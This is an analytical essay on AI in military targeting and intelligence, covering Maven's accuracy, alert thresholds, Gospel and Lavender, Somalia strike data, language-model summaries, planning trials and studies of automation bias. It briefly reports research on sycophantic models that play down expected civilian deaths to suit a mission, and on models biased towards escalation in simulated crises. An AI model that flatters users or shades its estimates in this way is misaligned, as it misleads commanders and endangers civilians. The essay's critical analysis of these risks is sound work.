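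Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans will always make the final decision. A headquarters can use the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more of them. Manson thinks the speed is weakening the ability to cross-check. Published figures give the number of targets struck but not the time people spent on each, so they cannot show whether she is right.

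### How often the labels are right

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. No newer figures seem to be public. The 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors developed and tested the software in 90-day cycles, so it has probably changed a good deal since then, and the 2024 figures don't measure how well the version used against Iran performed.

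Older accuracy figures vary widely. A week after the first combat trials, Defense One reported that the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Manson's book puts the first models below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Both accounts may be correct, since a model usually does best on scenes like those in its training pictures. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that changing weather made one algorithm worse and asked the developers to improve it.

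Confidence scores can also mislead. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force targeting tool that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data. In the terms Mandel and Barnes used for Canadian analysts, the tool was very badly calibrated. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance only if somebody has checked past scores against actual results in similar terrain and weather.

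Camouflage makes detection harder. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets at the front because soldiers hide them. He thought it worked better in large offensives against targets in the open.

A correct label may also give too little information. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected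 his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but the detection did not help to establish whether the men in it were enemies.

### Rare targets among many objects

Percentages such as 60 and 84 also do not account for how rare the targets are. In a hypothetical example that does not describe Maven, a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military targets. The detector finds 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else.

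| | Targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alerts, 90 are right, or about 15 per cent. An analyst who accepted them all would list more than five wrong objects for every real target. The detector's maker could still truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, because the detector classified 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate.

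The share of alerts that are right depends on how common targets are in the area being filmed. If the same detector were used over a military depot where half of the 10,000 objects were targets, it would give 4,500 true alerts and 250 false ones, so about 95 per cent of its alerts would be right. A unit that tests its software at a depot and then uses it over a town may therefore find that most alerts are false, even though the software is the same.

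Data fusion can help a great deal here. Suppose a radar with the same error rates as the camera, but unrelated mistakes, checks the 585 flagged objects. It confirms 81 of the 90 real targets and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77 per cent of the remaining alerts are right. If the second sensor is instead another camera that mistakes the same farm lorries for army lorries, the share of correct alerts stays at about 15 per cent, and each false alert now appears to have two sources.

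### Who sets the bar

Image-recognition software usually shows an alert only when the score passes a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also hides some real targets. Continuing the illustration, suppose a higher threshold cuts the share of targets found from 90 to 60 per cent and the share of other objects wrongly flagged from 5 to 0.5 per cent.

| Setting | Targets found | Targets missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
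|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bar | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Higher bar | 60 | 40 | about 50 | 55% |

No engineer can say which setting is better, because that depends on how much harm a missed target does compared with a false alert. Under the threshold formula, that comparison is the commander's to make, but whoever fixes the threshold in the software makes it for him.

Other people have their own reasons for moving the threshold. At two minutes per alert, the lower threshold gives the analysts more than 19 hours of checking and the higher one less than four. A tired section chief might raise it for that reason alone, while a staff under orders to find more targets might lower it. Either change could look like routine maintenance.

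The right bar also depends on what an alert leads to. A low bar makes sense if an alert only sends a drone back over the wood, because a false alert just wastes some fuel. But if an alert puts a lorry on a list for attack, a false one can kill the driver. A unit may set a low bar for searching and later, under pressure, start sending alerts straight to the target list without raising the bar, which puts drivers at much greater risk.

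Software that looks for reasons not to attack should have a low threshold for raising an alert. If a program searches video for children or ambulances, missing one may get people killed, while a false alert only means that someone has to look again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* makes the hopeful case that AI could make vetting faster and more accurate and give commanders more assurance that they are limiting harm to civilians. One of its examples is a Palantir demonstration at a trade show, so the article gives a reason to test the idea but no evidence yet that it works in war.

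Commanders can take back the decision about the software's alert setting without learning any programming. They can state how many false alerts they will accept for each real target, and have the staff test the software on recent footage of the area to find the setting that achieves that ratio. Someone then has to record each change to the setting and the reason for it.

### Gospel and Lavender

The fullest public account of a changing threshold for selecting targets concerns Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) include two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, in their review, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. They caution that people without privileged access can seldom tell exactly what part software played in a particular use of force. Most of what is known comes from journalists' interviews with unnamed officers.

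Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023 the Israeli army's website described it as a tool that produces targets quickly and gives a recommendation to a human analyst. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new software generated 100 a day during the fighting of 2021.

In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They reported that the Lavender software gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

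According to this account, the army approved general use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. From then on, an officer said, he spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. Another said the number of names depended on the threshold the army set. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

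The claimed 90 per cent is the share of marked people who were correctly marked. That is high compared with the illustration with 10,000 objects, where the same measure was 15 per cent, but it would still mean about 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 marked people. This figure is rough because nobody has published the sample, some of the wrongly marked people may have had looser ties to the armed groups, and the army did not attack everyone on the list. Checking whether the target is a man would catch almost none of the mistakes, because most of the people wrongly marked would also be men.

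Lack of staff does not fully explain such a short check. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names would have taken about 6,200 hours, or roughly three weeks' work for 50 officers. Even in a war, a large army could probably have found those officers if it had thought the check mattered.

The Israeli army denied the central claims, saying it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own orders.

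Part of the dispute may be about words, since a database that combines sources and sorts people by the result does much of what the officers described. Wording less easily explains the 20 seconds, because an independent examination takes longer. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly agree, but they are anonymous and were reported by the same journalists. The army has an interest in denying them and has released no records that would let outsiders decide who is right.

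### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, published in November 2026, tries to measure what happened to civilians after the US military began using target-finding software. According to Manson, the military brought Maven's image recognition to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures, and the last row is derived from them.

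| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average death toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher toll per strike.

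The higher toll may be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Even if the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap that wide would occur roughly one time in four.

The rules for strikes in Somalia had also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of the country an area of active hostilities. Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks, and the military came to use private contractors more. Each of these changes could increase the number of strikes and the danger to civilians, even without any software.

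It is also hard to know who carried out a strike in Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* calls the Airwars data an important source but warns that several countries fight there, so a Somali government statement about international partners does not always refer to the United States. If the count includes other countries' strikes, the comparison could be wrong in either direction.

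The analysis therefore cannot show that Maven killed more civilians, and Shabibi does not claim that it did. He concludes that no evidence supports the advocates' view that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they would probably look much the same if Maven had helped a little while looser rules did a lot of damage. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept, which published the analysis together, that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Testing whether Maven reduced harm would require a list of the strikes that used it, and the Pentagon rarely says which ones did.

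In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that image recognition had helped find targets for a series of strikes in Iraq that month. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When asked again about AI's part in the strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

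## Software that writes assessments and proposes plans

Analysts use language models, which are AI systems that produce text, to search and summarise reports and to draft assessments. The models also answer commanders' questions and suggest plans. Someone reading the result may not know which sentences came from a machine, so software's role in written intelligence can now be unclear, as it was in the Iraq strikes.

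### What the models do

According to CSIS, analysts using Maven Smart System can type questions in plain English, upload documents for a model to process, and set up assistants for recurring tasks. Another tool helps staff handle requests to share intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, said that models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns in thousands of detections. CSIS relied partly on Palantir's own documents and on a 2023 demonstration of features still in development, so its account is better evidence of what the tools are for than of how well they work.

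Interpreting intent is the hardest part of an intelligence officer's job. The commander at the river already knows the brigade is there and wants to know what it intends to do.

Far more people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for commercial models. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that it had 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with a model's help. Some of the agents answer questions about the law of armed conflict in place of printed manuals. Stanley also said the platform had delivered training to more than 30,000 people, about one user in forty.

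### Labels on machine-written products

NGA was probably the first US intelligence agency to routinely label AI-generated products. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that each one now has a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", meaning intelligence from imagery and maps. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that a grid on the label shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. Software fills in the grid. The agency has not published the full text or a picture of the label.

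Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the President to have this information so that they could judge the risk and ask further questions. The label gives them a reason to ask, but nothing in his description suggests that it includes the software's error rate in similar terrain or weather. The label could also easily be lost, because an officer who copies one sentence from the product into a briefing would not copy the border with it.

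The label may also fail to show software's influence on work that people finish. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who runs NGA's operations, said in June 2026 that analysts put images through computer vision first, which helps them know which ones to look at, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. An analyst may then write every word of a report about the chosen images. Both steps that Whitworth described would be human, although software had helped select the images.

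Less is known about the CIA. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) also says that no human took part. A report that an analyst checked and signed is a much smaller change than one that nobody checked. Neither article mentions a label.

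Ellis promised that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not do their thinking for them. Key judgements are the conclusions at the front of an assessment, so it is hard to draft them without doing some of the thinking. An analyst who would otherwise have to decide how likely an attack is can instead accept the draft's estimate unless he finds a reason to disagree.

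Software is more promising for checking drafts against standards. A simple program could have flagged the unapproved phrase "highly unlikely" in the National Intelligence Council's memo on Venezuela. It could also catch a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence.

### One summary, step by step

Suppose 40 reports reach the headquarters at the river overnight, and the J-2 uses a language model to reduce them to half a page. Five of the reports matter most.

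| What the file contains | What the summary might say | What the commander no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| A villager's report of bridging vehicles, graded F3 | Bridging vehicles are in a wood near the river | The source is untested |
| An ally's report of the same vehicles | Several sources report the vehicles | Both reports come from the villager |
| A drone crew saw no vehicles at the crossing from two to six | There are no vehicles at the crossing | Nobody was looking for the other 20 hours |
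| An engineer's note that the banks are too soft for heavy lorries | Nothing | A specialist doubts that a crossing is practical |
| The analysts' judgement that an attack is unlikely, with low confidence | An attack is possible | The odds, and how weak the evidence is |

Information can be lost before the model writes anything. These programs commonly split reports into short passages and give the model those that most resemble the question. The villager's grade is in the heading of his report, so the passage may not include it. The engineer's note is about rain and soil and does not mention an attack, so it ranks low and the model does not receive it.

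When a model combines passages from two services' reports, the reports look like independent agreement even if both rely on the same source. A human analyst could make the same mistake if an allied service hides its source, but could also phone the ally's liaison officer and ask. Telling the model to keep to half a page does more damage, because phrases such as "from two to six" and "with low confidence" are easy to cut when the sentence still reads well without them.

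A higher headquarters may then use the summary in one of its own. If somebody also saves the first summary in the database, a later search will return it as another report of bridging vehicles, and the villager's single sighting will appear three times.

Even a good summarising tool can lose many caveats over several rounds. If an assessment has five caveats and each round keeps any given one 90 per cent of the time, the chance that a particular caveat survives three rounds is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. If the losses are independent, the chance that all five survive is 0.73⁵, or about 21 per cent.

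People also drop caveats. In 2002, officials turned "we judge" into plain assertions in the public paper on Iraq's weapons. But several officers summarising the same file would probably leave out different things, and one might mention the engineer. If every headquarters uses the same model, all of their summaries may omit him.

Many tools link each sentence of a summary to the passage behind it. This helps a reader catch statements the model invented, but not omissions, because no link leads to a report the summary left out. A better protection is to store the grade, date and original source as fixed fields that the software copies and the model cannot rewrite. The form could also have a space for dissent that somebody must fill in, even if only with "none". A staff can test the arrangement by planting caveats in practice reports and counting how many reach the commander.

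### A model's "likely"

A language model writes one word at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the words before it, and selects one. After "An attack within 72 hours is", it might give "likely" a probability of 60 per cent and "unlikely" 30 per cent. The 60 per cent is the chance that "likely" comes next. It depends on the text engineers used to train the model and on their later adjustments, and it can be high even when an attack is improbable.

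In the river example, the model is given passages that mention bridging vehicles, artillery and a brigade on the bank. People write more about crossings that happened than about brigades that came forward and went home, so the model may call a crossing "likely" because that is how such text usually continues. The passages could also omit the brigade's record of one attack in ten approaches.

Asking the model for a number does not solve the problem, because the model produces "70 per cent" in the same way as any other words. The number may be accurate, but only a record of past answers can show that. Somebody has to collect the cases where the model answered "likely" and check whether the events happened 55 to 80 per cent of the time, the range the American scale gives for that word.

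Checking whether a model's probability terms match outcomes takes more cases than a busy staff might expect. Suppose the events a model labels "likely" happen only half the time. In a check of 20 such answers, the share of events that happened would still fall within the "likely" band of 55 to 80 per cent about 41 per cent of the time by luck. With 200 answers, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. Each new model has to be checked separately, and the Pentagon has ordered its contractors to remove the model that Maven's text tools relied on, after a dispute with the model's supplier.

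Software is easier to test than people in one way, because a staff can put thousands of old questions to a model in an afternoon, more than an analyst could answer in a career. The questions have to be about events after the model's training, or it may repeat a known outcome instead of forecasting. Mandel and Barnes scored thousands of forecasts by Canadian analysts, but no comparable score seems to be public for the models in Maven or GenAI.mil.

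CSET warns that language models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications for it and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. It also argues that no system can remove uncertainty about what an enemy will do, and that data on combat are scarce. Both limits also apply to human analysts, but a directive requires them to state their uncertainty.

### When the commander asks the software

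Until recently a commander who wanted to know something about the enemy usually had to ask the J-2. Stanley described Maven as one view shared by everyone from the operator at the front to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the President. He said it had more than 50,000 users, while CSIS estimated about 80,000. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon has also started Agent Network, a project to shorten the time between an intelligence discovery and a commander's decision.

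The software's obvious advantage is speed. A commander who asks it at three in the morning whether any bridging vehicles have moved since midnight can have an answer before the duty analyst finds the right drone log. Giving commanders information directly is not entirely new, since the Joint Chiefs already want urgent raw reports to reach the commander and the analysts at the same time.

Direct access also bypasses people who might soften the message. An analyst who has seen senior officials lose their jobs after unwelcome assessments may choose gentler words, but a commander who can open the original report does not depend on that analyst's courage. Software could also have helped readers of the 2002 Iraq estimate, who might have found the Energy Department's doubts about the aluminium tubes in a few seconds by asking for every dissent in the document.

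In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example of such a system working well. A target is about to move, so an analyst asks for new strike options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The software offers one, notes that the available bomb has a larger blast radius, and gives a new estimate of the harm to civilians. The commander and the military lawyer can then weigh letting the target escape against the added danger to civilians.

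They still think such systems threaten human judgement, because the software arranges the choices before any person sees them. They also warn of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. Their example is a system that plays down expected civilian deaths when an accurate figure would get in the way of the mission. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with commercial models, but the memo does not claim that any have happened in a military operation.

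A commander can also get a slanted answer by asking more than once. Suppose that, given the same evidence, the model rates an attack as likely in one answer out of five. A worried commander who asks the question five times in different words has a 67 per cent chance of seeing "likely" at least once (1 − 0.8⁵, if the answers are independent), and that may be the answer he remembers. A J-2 who received the same question five times would notice and might ask what was troubling him. With software, the commander can keep asking until he gets the answer he wants, without giving anybody an improper order.

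The J-2 may not know that the commander has asked. The staff could spend the morning explaining to the commander why an attack is unlikely when the commander has already read the opposite, and nobody will correct that first answer because nobody else saw it. The commander also misses what an analyst would volunteer, such as that cloud has hidden the crossing for two nights.

Direct questions make the most sense for facts that the commander can check, such as when a drone last filmed the wood. For questions that call for judgement, the screen could show the staff's current assessment next to the model's answer, and the J-2 could receive a log of the commander's questions. The commander would then keep much of the speed of asking directly, and the staff could still object. The J-2 would also learn from the log what the commander is worried about, which Sherman Kent thought analysts needed to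 know.

### Courses of action by machine

A course of action is one possible plan for the commander to choose or reject. The US Air Force has tested software that produces such plans in a series of trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In 2025, six industry teams and one military team typically built tools for each trial, and planners worked with and without the tools. Most of the published figures come from the Air Force's own public affairs staff, who had reason to present the results favorably.

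In the latest trial, in summer 2026, software recorded how planners performed with and without the tools. No comparison has been made public, and Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no results.

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the tools from earlier trials into a chain. The first tool suggested what the force could do to a target, the second ranked the weapons and other means of doing it, and the third added supporting aircraft and other help. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain said his team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Some of the gain may come from a week's practice. Errors also carry from one tool to the next. If each of the three tools were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, the final plan would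 be right about 91 per cent of the time.

The strongest results come from the third trial, held in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British operators. The best machine tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley calls these results initial.

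Several details favoured the machines. The scenario combined several services and kinds of warfare that Air Force training does not usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), so the human planners may do better on familiar problems. The simulation could not fully include weather, which staff added by hand as closed airfields and delays. The 97 per cent figure is also the best tool's score, which luck can raise. If seven tools were each truly right 85 per cent of the time and judges marked 30 plans from each, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93 per cent.

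Luck of that size is far too small to explain a gap of 49 points, so the best software very probably beat these planners on this kind of task. The figures don't cover how planners performed when they used the tools and then checked the output, which is how the Air Force says it would use them. One American lieutenant described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

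The second trial, earlier in 2025, shows why checking matters. Software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said not all the machine's plans would have worked. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

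Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as humans in the same trial. Both statements can be true, because human plans also fail. The official account adds that 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that one change to the algorithm would have raised that to above 90 per cent.

Checking plans can quickly shrink the software's advantage in speed. If an expert needs two minutes to look for a subtle error in each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of one company's 6,000 were valid, 1,800 would be bad, and nobody could read all 6,000 to find them. People would check only the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would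 largely determine the outcome.

| Trial | People without the tools | Software | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, for people using the tools | No figures published |
| September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
| Second trial of 2025 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Officially on par; 70% valid for one tool |
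| First trial of 2025 | Not stated | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people, by the Air Force's account |

A plan is valid if the force could carry it out with its aircraft, fuel and time. The trials did not test whether a valid plan would achieve the commander's purpose. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), a study by an Italian army officer, retells a joke about Pentagon officials who fed their counts of ships, tanks and ammunition into a computer in 1967, asked when they would win in Vietnam, and were told that they had won in 1965.

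In Vietnam, the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 per cent of American commanders had thought it a good measure. Gallitelli does not reject numbers, and neither should a planning staff. But fuel and flying time are easy for planning software to score, while a plan's effect on local people is not, so the top-ranked plan may be the best only on the measures somebody could enter.

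### Models in simulated crises

A valid plan can also start a larger war. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that in simulated nuclear crises, advanced language models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation when time was short. They think this could be because the models focus on tactical gains and give too little weight to political consequences. Their memo gives no figures for this research, so it is unclear how large the bias was or whether people would have done better in the same scenarios.

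A simulation is also an odd test for a model, which may continue the text as if it were writing a thriller. The exercise has no real casualties, and a small change in the instructions could alter the result. A model that only gives advice also doesn't launch anything itself, because a person still makes the decision.

But a biased adviser can influence the choice through the options it offers. Suppose the commander at the river asks for ten ways to deal with the brigade, and eight involve striking the east bank. He picks the mildest of the eight and believes he has been restrained, although a staff of cautious officers might have offered only one strike among the ten. The Air Force's trials would not reveal this problem, since all eight plans might be valid.

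Before a crisis, forces could test whether officers and models tend to escalate. They could give both the same scenarios, vary the time allowed, and count how often each recommends a more violent step than the enemy's last one. A model can take the test a thousand times in slightly different versions, which officers could not do. Some scenarios should call for force, because a model that always advised restraint would score well on escalation but be useless to a commander who needed to fight.

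## How well people check the machine

Armed forces rely on people to catch mistakes made by software that labels lorries or drafts plans. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Researchers have begun to measure how often people notice that a machine is wrong, though mostly in surveys where mistakes have no consequences.

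### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as when an analyst approves a strike on a farm lorry because the software labelled it a bridging vehicle. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An analyst might overlook bridging vehicles in a wood because the software drew no yellow box around them.

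Omissions are harder to catch because the analyst has no alert to check. In the earlier illustration, the detector missed 10 real targets among 9,415 objects it did not flag, so an analyst would have to look through about 940 objects to find one. Omissions can also put civilians at risk. If a program that marks protected buildings misses a clinic, a planner who trusts the program has no reason to look again.

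People can also trust software too little. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. If a commander tries to reduce automation bias by telling analysts to distrust the software, the analysts may start ignoring correct warnings.

### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) ran the largest experiment on military automation bias, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

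After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

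People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Those with the least background in AI switched after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

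Some of the AI's advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The figures measure how much people relied on the AI, which is only part of what a commander needs to know. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing.

More skilled people were also less likely to switch after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. An analyst who can identify a bridging vehicle unaided is therefore probably harder to mislead, but may gradually lose that skill by always starting from the software's label.

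### The same test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

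The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the comparison group an 18.2 per cent chance. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it was extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

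The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This probably exaggerates their distrust, because it counts everyone who kept their answer as having rejected the advice. The 236 cadets judged 1,180 aircraft in the easier rounds. Four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have had it. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's own answer.

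Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 per cent for the comparison group. The statistical analysis adjusts for this difference, but a group close to guessing is an odd standard for judging trust. The cadets also took the test three years after the comparison group, when more people had used AI.

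The researchers call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Other surveys, including one that Paul Lushenko ran in the US military in 2025, asked mainly about attitudes. Cadets' answers to a 12-minute survey are a poor guide to how an analyst would behave at the end of a night shift, and the test did not measure errors of omission.

The test also made every participant answer before seeing the advice. An analyst using Maven typically sees the object with a box and label already on it, so he may not have formed his own answer first. The rate in a targeting cell may therefore well be higher than the cadets' 8 per cent.

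### When better software makes people less careful

Lyell and Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a study of AI in army command systems, cites a stronger claim by Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

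That claim does not always hold. Suppose a program labels 99 of every 100 objects correctly and a bored analyst approves everything. One per cent of the approved list is wrong. If another program labels 85 of every 100 correctly, and an alert analyst catches 90 per cent of its mistakes without rejecting any correct labels, about 1.7 per cent of the approved list is wrong, so the more accurate program still gives the better list.

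If a change in conditions, such as snow or unfamiliar terrain, cuts the better program's accuracy from 99 to 85 per cent and the analyst still approves everything, 15 per cent of the list is wrong. Nobody may notice until an attack goes wrong, because the analyst stopped checking after months of good results.

### Patriot and Aegis crews

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. Both can identify and fire on threats without a human decision, while a person watches and can stop them. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the services gave similar systems to crews with very different training and rules.

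The US Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Critics said that training relied on rote drills instead of judgement, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In at least one of the shootdowns, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a misidentified target.

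The missile attacks the crews were watching for were also rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms for nine real ones. Many of those flights never came near a Patriot, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why crews who had practised mainly for missiles were badly prepared for so many friendly aircraft.

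John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led efforts to improve the crews' vigilance after the shootdowns, attributes them in *Patriot Wars* to a mixture of human and machine failures. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Breaking Defense reports that the F-18 was lost after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control. One accident cannot show that such measures are useless, but it does show that a crew with the power to stop a mistake can still let it happen.

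The Navy leaned towards relying on people. A 1991 training manual warned crews that their identification equipment might be faulty, and several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft on an Aegis ship, even when the system could do it alone. Yet in July 1988 one such ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, although the system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark the year before.

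Kahn and colleagues think the crew failed to take in what the system showed them, whereas the West Point study describes the crew as rejecting the system's output. Better displays might help in the first case, but sailors who saw a reading and disbelieved it need a reason to trust it.

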